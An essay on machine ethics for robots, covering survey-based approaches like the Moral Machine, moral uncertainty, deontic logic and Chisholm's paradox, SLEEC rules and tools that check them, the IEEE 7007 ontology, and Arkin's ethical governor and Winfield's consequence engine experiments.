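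*The Moral Machine Experiment*, published by Edmond Awad and colleagues in *Nature* in 2018, reports results from almost 40 million decisions collected from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The researchers compared 130 countries and found three clusters. The Western one contained North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one was largely Latin American. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one.

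The players do not represent the world's population. They chose to take part, and they needed an internet connection and some interest in the game. Most of those who filled in an optional questionnaire were men, in their twenties or thirties, with a college education. Forty million answers from such a group can measure its preferences very precisely but provide little information about the preferences of people outside it, such as elderly women in villages.

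The game also gave players no way to say that lives should be treated equally. They had to choose between, say, an old man and a young woman. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this trolley-like format had produced the players' apparent wish to treat lives unequally. When Bigman and Gray let people say that the car should treat both equally, most of them chose that.

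A year before the results came out, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry drew up twenty rules for automated driving. One of them strictly prohibits cars from distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Another rule puts human life before animals and property, which matches the players' preferences. But a car that followed the players' preference for the young would break the German rule against distinguishing by age.

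The commission was right not to treat this as a matter for a vote. A rule that gave old people less protection would make their safety on the road depend on something they cannot change, and they would have good reason to object no matter how large the majority against them was. Forbidding cars to use a pedestrian's age also has a practical advantage, because the cars do not need to estimate it.

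### Why approval does not make a rule right

Bonnefon, one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, makes a good case for asking the public in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Morality and AI*. A list of principles such as beneficence and respect for autonomy does not settle what a machine should do when those principles conflict. If people want machines to decide as humans would wish, somebody has to find out what humans wish. Scheutz and Malle similarly hope that experiments will inform the requirements a robot must meet to make its actions as acceptable to people as possible.

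But an acceptable action may still be wrong. The philosopher David Hume pointed out that facts alone do not imply anything about what ought to be. The fact that most people approve of a rule implies that a robot ought to follow it only if we add a premise, such as that robots ought to do whatever most people approve of. This premise is implausible, because majorities have approved of slavery and of denying women the vote. Thomsen thinks that some prohibitions can follow from facts, but his argument also needs an extra premise, that the agent cares about something lasting.

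People may also approve of a rule as long as it applies to others. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Moral Science Behind Self-Driving Cars* describes a study in which 76% of participants thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its single passenger, but people were not very keen to use a car that might be programmed to kill them. Either answer could count as the public's view. If a regulator required cars to sacrifice their passengers in such cases, perhaps nobody would buy them.

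Surveys can still show designers harms they have overlooked, and designers who are all alike are at real risk of overlooking some. Bonnefon cites research by Purcell and colleagues which found that people who build AI tend to differ from the general population in the moral values they favour for machines, partly because the workforce is so homogeneous. Surveys can also help to choose between defensible rules, such as whether a cart should pass people on the left or the right, but they are much less suitable for deciding whose life counts for more. The same caution applies to the human votes on robots' behaviour in the ASIMOV benchmark, a test for robots run by large AI models.

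### What a designer can do about moral disagreement

If neither the law nor a majority settles the matter, the designer has to rely on moral theories, which philosophers have disagreed about for more than two thousand years. A manufacturer cannot wait for them to agree, but it can proceed in several ways without knowing which theory is true.

The safest approach is to look for rules on which the ethical theories agree. A utilitarian, a Kantian and a virtue ethicist would give different reasons why a robot cart should not ram a patient to save ten seconds, but all would accept the rule. The theories probably agree on much of a robot's everyday behaviour. The method fails in the cases people argue about, such as when a patient whose life is at risk refuses a pill.

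For such cases, some philosophers propose weighing the theories against one another. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a version of this in their 2020 book *Moral Uncertainty*. The designer first decides how much confidence each theory deserves, then scores each action by each theory, multiplies the scores by the confidence and adds them up. Here is an example with invented numbers for the refused pill:

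| Action | Duty-based score (60% confidence) | Utilitarian score (40% confidence) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave and say nothing | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Call the nurse | 8 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Hide the pill in the yoghurt | −10 | 10 | −2.0 |

The method selects calling the nurse, although this is not the top-ranked option under either theory. This is an attractive feature, since sensible people often choose a compromise that is tolerable under both theories.

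However, the result depends on a common scale that may not exist. Multiplying all the utilitarian scores by ten would not change which action utilitarianism recommends, but the weighted totals would become 6 for leaving, 28.8 for the nurse and 34 for the yoghurt. The robot would then deceive the patient, and nothing in either theory determines which set of numbers is correct. A designer who uses this method should at least check whether reasonable changes to the scores change the recommendation, because if they do, the method has not resolved the disagreement between the theories.

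Another option is to let the people who will live with the robot decide. A hospital's ethics committee could choose the rule about refused pills, and a Japanese hospital might choose differently from an American one. Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione (2021), in *Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design. Learning from Autonomous Cars Ethics*, recommend something similar. They compared what matters ethically for robots in transport, industry, medicine, social life, entertainment and war, and concluded that teams from several disciplines must set the priorities for each application. Although the three share a framework, they ranked the requirements independently and disagreed about how important some were for a given type of robot. A committee of nurses, patients and engineers will presumably need a way to settle disputes as well as to find out what each group values.

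Local choice needs limits, because a ward could vote to serve private patients first, and a town could vote for cars that give way only to residents. The German rule on personal features is a good model because it excludes some options and leaves the rest open. Local choice also works better for machines that stay in one place, since a car that changed its ethics at every border would be hard to test and would confuse pedestrians.

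The designer can also have the robot hand the decision to a person. This suits the case of the refused pill, and Bigman and Gray found that people are averse to machines making moral decisions. But two nurses may disagree about what to do, and the designer still needs a rule for what the robot does while it waits.

Handing a decision to a person is honest only if they have enough time and information to make it. Bonnefon describes a study by Arnestad and colleagues in which people strongly preferred cars that let the driver take back control. After a crash, however, this option made them blame the machine less, even if no driver could have used it in time. A manufacturer could therefore escape some blame by adding a button that is useless in an emergency.

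### Whether rules can capture moral judgement

Some philosophers think that all these methods wrongly assume that the right answer, once found, could be written down as a rule. The classic statement of the opposite view is John McDowell's 1979 article *Virtue and Reason*, which argues that however carefully people formulate a moral code, there will be cases where applying it mechanically is plainly wrong, and that a good person recognises these cases without applying a further rule. In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used this idea against autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. They argued that if moral judgement cannot be codified, a machine that only follows a code cannot make moral judgements properly.

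Suppose the hospital cart has a rule to give way to stretchers. It delays blood for an operation by letting an empty stretcher pass, so the hospital limits the rule to occupied stretchers. Then it delays blood again by giving way to a patient on the way to a routine scan, so the hospital adds an exception for urgent deliveries. Soon the cart makes a dying patient wait because someone has marked a box of gloves as urgent. Each correction is sensible, but the list of exceptions may never be complete. Thomsen likewise holds that no specific commandment is valid in all circumstances.

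The best reply is that a robot with a narrow job needs only a narrow set of rules. The cart can decide who goes first in a corridor without knowing what justice is, and perhaps a dozen rules would let it do so acceptably almost all the time. They would not capture what a wise porter knows, but the hospital only needs the cart to behave acceptably. The comparison of different robots by Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues partly supports this reply. They observe, for example, that privacy matters least for an industrial robot, which senses little about people and works in a restricted setting, more for a self-driving car, and most for a social robot. Many ethical questions therefore hardly arise for a given machine.

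This reply is convincing for many robots, but even a robot with a narrow job can end up in situations that have nothing to do with that job. The cart only delivers things, but someone may collapse or a fire may break out in the building where it works. Its designers can add a general rule for anything unexpected, such as to stop and call for help. That is usually a good rule, but in a fire a stopped cart may block the way out. The number of rules a robot needs therefore depends on where it works as well as on its task, which is another reason to keep some robots away from the public. The reply does not help at all with a household humanoid whose maker advertises that it can do anything.

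The German commission took a similar view of the hardest cases. It held that a genuine choice between one life and another depends on the particular situation, and that nobody can standardise or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. It still wanted cars to avoid such situations through careful driving, and it suggested that an independent public agency collect the lessons from accidents.

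## Writing ethical rules in a form a machine can read

Once people have agreed on a rule, someone has to write it in a notation that software can process. These notations range from simple charts of yes-or-no questions to rich logics with symbols for duty, belief and time. Richer notations can express more, but fewer people can check what their rules mean.

### A decision tree that spares ladybirds

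An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner sucks up any small thing in its path, crumb or beetle. *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) describes one that would spare ladybirds and other harmless animals. Its rules form a decision tree, a chart in which the answer to each question leads to another question or to an action. While vacuuming, the robot checks whether anything is in its way, then whether it is an animal and, if so, how big it is. A cat is too big for the nozzle. If the animal would fit, as a ladybird would, the robot stops and, if necessary, alerts its owner.

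Bendel attaches numbered notes to the questions, giving the reasons for each choice. Some reasons are moral, while others concern cost or safe operation, and a manufacturer could print them all in the manual. He calls the moral assumptions "crude and simple" and does not expect everyone to share them. Someone who wants a vacuum cleaner to get rid of spiders could buy a modified, less animal-friendly version. Bendel concludes that household robots do not need a global ethics, because they can follow their owners' morality. This is convincing for a vacuum cleaner that encounters beetles, but a care robot's owner may be a hospital or a worried son, whose morality the patient may not share.

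When Bendel published the tree, LADYBIRD was still a design that his students were going to turn into a prototype. Even so, the tree is a good format for a small job, because anyone can check it by following each path to its end. It works less well for larger jobs, since ten yes-or-no questions can lead to 1,024 endings.

A decision tree also contains only actions. If the vacuum cleaner sucks up a ladybird because its camera is dirty, nothing in the tree represents that it should not have.

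### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, can represent that fact. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright started its modern development in 1951. Bench-Capon and Modgil note that machines that reason with explicit ethical rules often use it.

It adds one new symbol to ordinary logic. If *p* stands for a statement such as "the robot enters the bathroom", then O(*p*) means that *p* ought to be the case. With ¬ for "not", the symbol O is enough to define prohibition and permission:

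- F(*p*) = O(¬*p*): the robot must not enter if it ought to stay out.
- P(*p*) = ¬O(¬*p*): the robot may enter if it has no duty to stay out.

The standard version of deontic logic has an axiom that obligations do not conflict, ¬(O(*p*) ∧ O(¬*p*)), where ∧ means "and". Under this axiom, the robot cannot have both a duty to enter the bathroom and a duty to stay out. Under another axiom, if it ought to be that *p* implies *q*, and it ought to be that *p*, then it ought to be that *q*, so O(*p* → *q*) and O(*p*) together give O(*q*).

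The logic has no axiom leading from O(*p*) to *p*, because with such an axiom every robot would do its duty by definition, and there would be no way to describe one that had failed.

The ban on conflicts is more controversial. When two patients call for help at the same moment, a robot may seem to have a duty to go to each of them. Standard deontic logic treats this as a contradiction in the rules, since going to one patient means not going to the other. This helps engineers find such clashes before the robot goes on sale, but it gives a robot already in use no way to choose between the patients.

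### Chisholm's paradox with a care robot

In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm found a problem that arises even when the rules seem sensible. In a version with a care robot, *m* stands for "the robot brings the medicine on time" and *c* for "the robot calls the nurse".

| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The robot ought to bring the medicine on time. | O(*m*) |
| It ought to be that, if the robot brings it on time, it does not call the nurse. | O(*m* → ¬*c*) |
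| If the robot does not bring it on time, it ought to call the nurse. | ¬*m* → O(*c*) |
| The robot does not bring it on time. | ¬*m* |

A hospital could easily adopt these rules, and robots are sometimes late. Yet the four statements contradict one another in standard deontic logic:

1. O(*m*) and O(*m* → ¬*c*) give O(¬*c*), so the robot ought not to call the nurse.
2. ¬*m* and ¬*m* → O(*c*) give O(*c*), so the robot ought to call the nurse.
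3. O(*c*) and O(¬*c*) cannot both be true, because obligations do not conflict.

In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the robot could derive a duty to throw the medicine out of the window. Dropping the axiom against conflicts would not solve the problem, because the robot would still have a duty to call and a duty not to. From these two duties it could still derive a duty to do anything, using the axiom that extends duties to their logical consequences.

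The translation gives the two "if" sentences different forms, but using the same form for both doesn't solve the problem, because it makes one of them redundant. If the rule about not calling becomes *m* → O(¬*c*), it follows from the fact that the medicine is late, since logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. If the rule about calling becomes O(¬*m* → *c*), it follows from the duty to be on time. In the original English, neither rule follows from the other statements in the list.

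One solution is to make the condition part of the duty. In conditional deontic logic, O(*c* | ¬*m*) means that the robot ought to call the nurse *given that* the medicine is late. The designer ranks the possible outcomes, and a duty holds under a condition if the robot fulfils it in the best outcomes that meet the condition. Here the outcomes, from best to worst, are medicine on time without a call, medicine on time with a needless call, late medicine with a call, and late medicine without a call. The robot doesn't call in the best outcome overall, but it does in the best outcome with late medicine, so the two duties hold under different conditions and no longer clash.

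The robot must also determine which condition to use. If it is running late but could still arrive in time, it should hurry instead of calling the nurse. A designer could therefore program it to reason only from facts it can no longer change.

Another solution is to use *defeasible* rules, which hold unless an exception or a stronger rule overrides them. The robot might have a rule not to disturb the nurse and a stronger rule to call her when medicine is late. When the deadline passes, both rules apply and the robot follows the stronger one. In defeasible logic, unlike ordinary logic, a new fact can remove a conclusion that followed from earlier facts, which is closer to how people reason about duties.

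One drawback of defeasible rules is that they can make a breach of a duty look like an exception to it. A robot told to bring medicine no longer has to if the doctor cancels the prescription. If the robot gets lost, it still ought to have brought the medicine, and the hospital will want to know that it failed. The rule "bring the medicine, unless you are late, in which case call the nurse" treats lateness as an acceptable excuse.

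Some logics also record who has a duty and when. *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018) uses a logic whose obligation operator specifies an agent, a time, a condition and an action to do or avoid. Other operators represent knowledge, belief, desire and intention. The paper applies this logic to virtue ethics, which is harder to formalise than theories about duties or consequences.

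Govindarajulu and colleagues base their solution on the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's view that people learn what virtue is by admiring particular individuals. The machine observes someone's action, which triggers a formal counterpart of admiration, and then studies that person to learn general traits from a small number of observations. They call the formalisation embryonic. It also requires somebody to assign values to states of the world, so whom the machine admires will depend partly on how outcomes are scored, even though virtue ethics was supposed to offer an alternative to scoring outcomes.

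### SLEEC rules and the curtains

Few nurses or lawyers could check a page of such formulas, so a group at the University of York developed rules that stay close to ordinary English but follow a fixed pattern. They are called SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) explains how to derive them, using the example of a robot that helps people get dressed at home.

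The process starts from general principles. These include the philosopher W. D. Ross's seven basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, as well as principles from law, professional codes and local custom. Townsend and colleagues do not rank the principles because they think each one's importance depends on the situation.

Users, carers, lawyers and engineers then look for a proxy, or concrete stand-in, for each principle. For example, letting the user give instructions is a proxy for respecting her autonomy. They match the proxy to something the robot can do, such as recognising speech. This gives them a preliminary rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to.

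The group next considers that the user may be undressed and her neighbours could see in. It therefore adds an exception, or *defeater*: unless she is undressed, in which case the robot leaves the curtains closed and tells her why. This protects her privacy, but she may become very upset when a machine refuses her order in her own home, so the group adds another defeater: unless she is highly distressed, in which case the robot opens the curtains.

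Like the hospital cart's rule about stretchers, this rule could always have more exceptions. Townsend and colleagues mention that the robot could safely open the curtains at night if the lights were off. They recommend stopping when further changes no longer increase anyone's confidence in the rule. Some conflicts between principles may have no solution that everyone accepts, in which case they say the process should at least identify the disagreement.

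They present the method as a proof of concept, and the finished rule has an obvious weakness. It doesn't tell the robot to offer a distressed, undressed woman a dressing gown before opening the curtains, as a human carer probably would. The group left this out because they started from a command about curtains and then worked out when to refuse it. Listing the robot's other options at each step might have produced a better rule.

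*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023) translates rules of this pattern into ordinary logic. The hardest word to translate is "unless". "*p* unless *q*" means only "if not *q*, then *p*", and it leaves open what happens if *q* is true. For example, "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" does not imply that she stays away if she is in Rome, though it may seem to, because a speaker could add without contradiction that she might join remotely from there. SLEEC rules use the words "in which case" to specify what happens if *q* is true.

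The translation uses three letters for what the robot senses: *a* if the user asks for open curtains, *d* if she is dressed and *h* if she is highly distressed. Another three stand for duties: *o* to open the curtains, *n* not to open them and *s* to say why not. The whole rule then becomes:

(*a* ∧ *d* → *o*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ ¬*h* → *n* ∧ *s*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ *h* → *o*)

When the user asks for open curtains, there are four possible cases:

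| State of the user | Duty of the robot |
|---|---|
| Dressed, not highly distressed | Open the curtains |
| Dressed, highly distressed | Open the curtains |
| Undressed, not highly distressed | Leave them closed and say why |
| Undressed, highly distressed | Open the curtains |

Troquard and colleagues also wrote the rule in two standard logic-programming languages, Prolog and Answer Set Programming, and the programs derived the right duties in the cases they tried. They proved that deciding whether a set of SLEEC rules implies a given duty is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every set of rules. Trying every combination of twenty yes-or-no facts, for example, would take more than a million checks. This is unlikely to slow a care robot with a few dozen rules, because existing software solves most problems of this kind quickly.

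The translation is simple because it has no O operator. "The robot has a duty to open the curtains" becomes the letter *o*, with no internal structure. This avoids Chisholm's paradox, but it also removes the axiom that obligations do not conflict. In this logic, *o* and *n* (the duty to keep the curtains closed) are unrelated statements that can both be true. A robot could therefore derive both duties without any sign of an error, unless an engineer had added a line to make them mutually exclusive.

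### How software finds bad rules

When a dozen people with different training write rules over several months, some of the rules will probably clash. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe software that looks for such problems. Their example is a robot arm on wheels that helps a person with mild physical and cognitive impairments to cook pasta, and calls for help in an emergency. Three of its rules, in plain English, are:

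- When it is time for a meal, tell the user within ten minutes, unless she is busy, in which case remind her later.
- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When someone is lying on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call within four minutes.

Each rule looks reasonable, but a robot cannot always obey both. If the user falls and tells the robot not to call anyone, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the smoke rule requires a call within the next two minutes while the fall rule forbids one for the next three.

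Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling to one minute. The robot then still has a minute to call, even if the alarm sounds at the moment of the fall. This removes the clash, but a user who has fallen and refuses help can then count on the robot to respect her wish for only one minute, whether or not there is a fire. An exception for fires would have protected her better. People have to choose how to resolve the conflicts the software finds, and a remedy that looks purely technical may have moral drawbacks.

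The software also finds a more dangerous mistake. An unconscious person cannot assent, so under the fall rule the robot would not call for help for someone who urgently needs it. Calinescu and colleagues classify the rules as over-restrictive because the rules prevent something the robot exists to do. They solve this by applying the ban only if the person is responsive. The robot must then also be able to check for responsiveness, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether the person answers.

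Rules can also be redundant, when obeying one always means obeying another. For example, a rule to call within five minutes of a smoke alarm would add nothing to the rule to call within two. Redundant rules do no harm at first, but they can cause confusion later if someone changes one and forgets the other. A set of rules may also be insufficient, so that a robot could obey all of them and still do something its makers wanted to prevent.

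Two tools carry out these checks. SLEEC-TK translates the rules into a mathematical description of events in time and compares them in pairs, looking for conflicts and redundancy. LEGOS-SLEEC translates the whole set into logic and searches for a sequence of events that satisfies all the rules at once, so it can catch a problem that arises only when three or more rules apply together. It can also detect over-restrictive and insufficient rules if people have listed what the robot must be able to do and what it must never do. For example, it could reveal the problem with the unconscious user only after someone had stated that the robot should be able to help such a person.

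Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the tools with these few rules and give no figures for how the tools perform on larger sets. But the example shows that three short rules can contain two serious mistakes, and most people would probably miss the one about the fire.

Consistent rules do not guarantee a well-behaved robot. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that SLEEC rules govern how a machine responds to particular circumstances, not its overall goals. According to Costantini (2024), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, checking a robot before it goes into service is not enough if it continues to learn, so some checking has to take place while it runs.

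### A shared vocabulary in IEEE 7007

The York group's rules use words such as "user" and "assent", and another manufacturer may mean something different by them. An *ontology* can prevent such misunderstandings. Here the word means a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain, with their definitions and relations. The engineering association IEEE (2021) published one for ethically driven robots as its standard 7007. *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues, 2023) gives an overview of it. Edson Prestes, a co-author of the paper, chaired the group that wrote the standard.

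IEEE 7007 contains five connected ontologies:

- The top-level ontology defines basic terms such as object, event, situation and plan.
- The ontology of norms and ethical principles relates an agent's plans and actions to the norms they should satisfy. It has a category for ethical dilemmas, in which norms conflict or no choice is clearly acceptable.
- The data privacy ontology covers personal data, consent and the parties that control or process the data.
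- The transparency ontology describes explanations. For example, a head nurse may ask a robot why a medicine arrived late, and the robot may answer that another nurse cancelled the order.
- The ontology of ethical violations describes what happens when an agent breaks a norm, including how someone detects the breach and who bears responsibility.

The standard states its definitions in the Common Logic Interchange Format (CLIF), a way of typing logical formulas so that computers can exchange them. A simplified version of its statement about personal data would look like this:

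```
(forall (x)
  (if (PersonalData x)
      (and (InformationArtifact x)
           (exists (p) (and (Person p) (about x p))))))
```

In words, every piece of personal data is an information artefact about some person. Under the standard, any digital file with information about someone is personal data. A care robot therefore creates personal data when it records that a patient has refused her pill, and the designers have to consider who may read the record.

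The standard does not specify which norms a robot should follow or which ethical theory is correct. Houghtaling and colleagues show how an engineer might add norms, using the example of a robot that advises rescue teams during floods. One of its norms forbids evacuating people into an unsafe area. They write this norm as a rule in the Semantic Web Rule Language, which is less expressive than CLIF but more familiar to many software developers. If an unsafe area is the destination of a planned evacuation and the norm applies to that evacuation, the norm becomes active and the robot disables the action.

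The standard does, however, take a position on responsibility. Under its axioms, a robot that acted alone cannot be held responsible for breaking a norm. If a badly assembled part makes a care robot dispense medicine late, for instance, the company that designed the robot may be responsible. A robot can share responsibility only for certain ethical violations, and only as part of a group that includes people. This is close to Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü's idea of functional responsibility within a network, though it gives the robot a smaller part.

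There is little evidence that robot makers use IEEE 7007. Houghtaling and colleagues expected better validation once people had developed and deployed applications. The flood robot is an illustration, not a product. *The first global ontological standard for ethically driven robotics and automation systems* (Prestes, Houghtaling and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the standard, has 14 citations according to one university's record. That count is a weak sign of interest among researchers and doesn't measure use in industry. IEEE still lists the standard as active, and the same group is working on a companion standard about the risks of AI. A shared vocabulary becomes more useful as more people adopt it, so the first companies to use this one have little to gain.

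### From sensor readings to words

None of these notations specifies when a word applies. The formula for the curtains contains *h*, but the robot still needs a way to determine whether *h* is true at ten past eight on a particular morning.

Even "ladybird" is difficult to define for a machine. Bendel proposes that the vacuum cleaner look for a reddish or yellowish colour, then for dots on the wings and finally for the shape of the whole animal. Colour and dots are not enough, because a piece of pizza may have both. "Undressed" is harder, since a person in a towel may count as dressed in front of a nurse but not in front of the neighbours. "Distressed" is harder still, because the dressing robot would have to infer distress from the user's speech and face with software that has learned from examples. "Harm" may be the hardest, because it includes humiliation and lost opportunities, which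 no sensor measures.

Missing information also causes problems. In Troquard and colleagues' programs, "not dressed" is true whenever the program has no record that the user is dressed, and "not highly distressed" works the same way. If the camera fails, the robot therefore treats the user as undressed and not highly distressed, and leaves the curtains closed. This protects her privacy but is a bad choice if she is panicking.

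Information can also go out of date. Calinescu and colleagues note that a person's consent may remain valid for days or weeks, while a robot processes its sensor data many times a second. Somebody has to decide how often the robot should ask for consent again. A robot that asks too rarely may act against the person's wishes, but she may agree to anything to stop it asking every few minutes.

In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose writing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. This suits a word like "distressed", which has no sharp boundary. But someone still has to decide which voices count as distressed to degree 0.6, and the robot must eventually either open the curtains or leave them closed.

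Errors in detection can defeat the purpose of a rule even if the robot applies it perfectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks for open curtains 1,000 times while undressed, and that she is highly distressed on 20 of those occasions. The robot's software recognises 90% of cases of high distress and wrongly reports it in 5% of the others. The robot would open the curtains 67 times. She would be highly distressed on 18 of those occasions, and on the other 49 the robot would expose her to the street when she was not distressed enough to justify it.

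An engineer could make the detector less sensitive, but the robot would then refuse more often when she really was highly distressed. Whoever sets the threshold is making an ethical choice about how much privacy to give up to prevent a given amount of distress, and that choice does not appear in the SLEEC rule. The designers could at least write the threshold next to the rule and give their reasons, as Bendel did for his vacuum cleaner.

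## How a robot applies ethical rules when it acts

Even a well-written rule is useful only if the robot can apply it in time. Suppose a hospital delivery cart is rolling down a corridor when a porter comes round the corner with a patient on a stretcher. The cart's software has to do five things within a second or two:

1. Recognise the facts that matter morally, here a patient on a stretcher and a corridor too narrow for both.
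2. List the possible actions, such as carrying on, stopping or backing into a doorway.
3. Test each action against rules, or score its likely results.
4. Carry out an action that passes the test or has the best score.
5. Record the facts, the options and the reason for the choice.

Engineers have tried designs that differ mainly in how they test or score actions. Some compare a proposed action with a list of prohibitions, while others simulate its results. Neither method works if the software's information is wrong.

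### Recognising what matters in a scene

To judge how dangerous an object is, a robot must also consider who might encounter it. A loose rug is a minor hazard for a nurse but a serious one for a patient on crutches. In *Designing robots that do no harm*, Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) therefore treat danger as a relation between a feature of an object and a particular person's vulnerability. One member of the team is building a *harm ontology* on this principle. Computer vision identifies the objects and people in view, and a network of stored facts connects, for example, the rug's loose edge with people who are unsteady on their feet. The ontology will also cover financial loss and harm to people's dignity.

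The robot must also have some limit on which harms it should prevent, which Hutler and colleagues call its sphere of responsibility. This limit depends on the robot's task and abilities. A care robot that cannot climb stairs cannot catch someone who falls on the upper floor, but perhaps it should call an ambulance if it hears the fall. A surgical robot that leaves a sponge inside a patient has caused the infection that follows, even though its error was an omission. But a robot may have no duty to stop a competent adult from taking a risk.

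The same physical event can be a harm in one setting and not in another. A surgical robot must treat an accidental nick in an artery as a harm, but not the planned incision. To tell them apart, it needs information about which operation it is performing, which a picture of the wound doesn't contain. Hutler and colleagues call their technology for this "moral-scene assessment", and were still developing it when they described it.

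Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, add that the presence of other people matters, because a care robot may not need to step in if a nurse is already there. They consider it hard to perceive risk accurately even in a controlled environment. In the best-known experiments, the researchers avoided this problem by using overhead cameras to supply everyone's position and programming in which places were dangerous.

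### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology made the earliest practical proposal for an *ethical governor*, a component that checks a robot's proposed action and can block it. He designed it for military robots. In the 2017 Robohub interview *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, he describes it as a separate component added at the end of an existing control system. When the rest of the system proposes to fire, the governor allows or blocks it.

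The governor denies permission if the target is a civilian or someone who has surrendered, if a drone is outside the zone where its orders allow it to fire, or if the weapon would damage a church, a mosque or similar cultural property. It also estimates the damage to the surroundings and checks that this is acceptable for the target, whose importance a human decides beforehand.

Arkin's design has three other parts:

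- *Ethical behaviour control* puts constraints into each of the robot's individual behaviours, so that fewer bad proposals reach the governor.
- The *ethical adaptor* imitates guilt. If a strike does more damage than the robot predicted, the adaptor makes it less likely to fire in similar circumstances, and after enough such errors the robot stops firing altogether.
- The *responsibility advisor* draws on past cases from legal, medical or military experts.

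The adaptor can only make the robot more restrained. Arkin left out most machine learning because he feared that a robot might start to generalise about whom it could target.

Arkin's team tested a prototype in simulation and did not intend it for the field. According to New Scientist, the simulated drones could choose not to shoot, or try to minimise casualties near a protected place such as a school or hospital. This shows that the governor can apply its rules when it has the right facts. It is much weaker evidence that a real drone could obey the laws of war, because the drone would first have to distinguish a civilian from a soldier. Arkin recommends such systems only for narrow tasks, such as clearing a building, and not for modern counter-insurgency.

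A governor that can only block actions makes inaction the default. That is sensible for a weapon, but not for a cart blocking an escape route. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) notes more generally that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension.

The later version for health care can start an action as well as prevent one. Arkin and his colleagues designed this *intervening ethical governor* for people with early Parkinson's disease and their carers. The disease can stiffen a patient's face, so a carer may wrongly conclude that the patient is indifferent or hostile, and their relationship deteriorates. The robot watches both people and steps in when either behaves unacceptably. Its rules come from occupational therapy guides instead of the laws of war.

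Winfield, Michael and colleagues describe a version in which the robot can detect how loudly the patient is speaking, whether she has stood up to leave and whether the health adviser has asked her to take a medicine. They tested it in four scenarios called "yelling", "quiet", "stay-in-the-room" and "safety-first". In "safety-first", the robot might warn the adviser that the patient has reacted badly to the medicine before.

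Arkin says the hard part is recognising when someone is violating the patient's dignity. Loudness is a poor guide, since a patient may shout because she is deaf, and a carer can humiliate her while speaking quietly. At the time of the interview, the team was testing the robot with people aged 50 or older and had not yet tried it with Parkinson's patients.

### The consequence engine

A governor with a list of prohibitions has little to offer when the robot needs to rescue somebody. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, therefore gave a robot a *consequence engine*, which simulates each possible action and compares the results. Every half second, it goes through these steps:

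1. Take the current positions and directions of the robot and everyone nearby.
2. For each possible action, simulate the next ten seconds.
3. Score the danger to each individual, for example 0 for safe, 4 for a slow collision and 10 for a fall into a hole.
4. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, keep the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, keep only the actions that are least dangerous for the human.
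5. Pass the result to the robot's ordinary controller, which chooses where to move.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a human who is walking towards a hole:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human |
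| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |

A robot that considered only its own safety would go left or stand still. But the human's safety differs across the four cases, so the engine selects "ahead right", and the robot accepts a collision to prevent a fall. The rule thus allows a small harm to avoid a greater one, which a simple ban on bumping into people would not.

The half-second cycle limits how many actions the robot can consider. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds, or about 30 actions of ten seconds each. The trials therefore used a grid of 30 points the robot could move to, and a formula that favoured points near its goal or, in an emergency, near whoever was in danger.

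### Thirty-three attempts to save two robots

Winfield and colleagues ran the trials with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Other e-pucks stood in for people. They could not detect the hole but turned away from obstacles, so the ethical robot could save one by getting in its way.

On its own, the ethical robot avoided the hole every time. When one other robot headed for the hole, the ethical robot left its route, deflected that robot and then continued to its goal in every run. The researchers then sent two robots towards the hole from equal distances. Over 33 runs, the ethical robot saved at least one of them in about 58% of cases and both in 9%, which works out to both in 3 runs, one in 16 and neither in 14. Gizmodo also gives the figure of 14.

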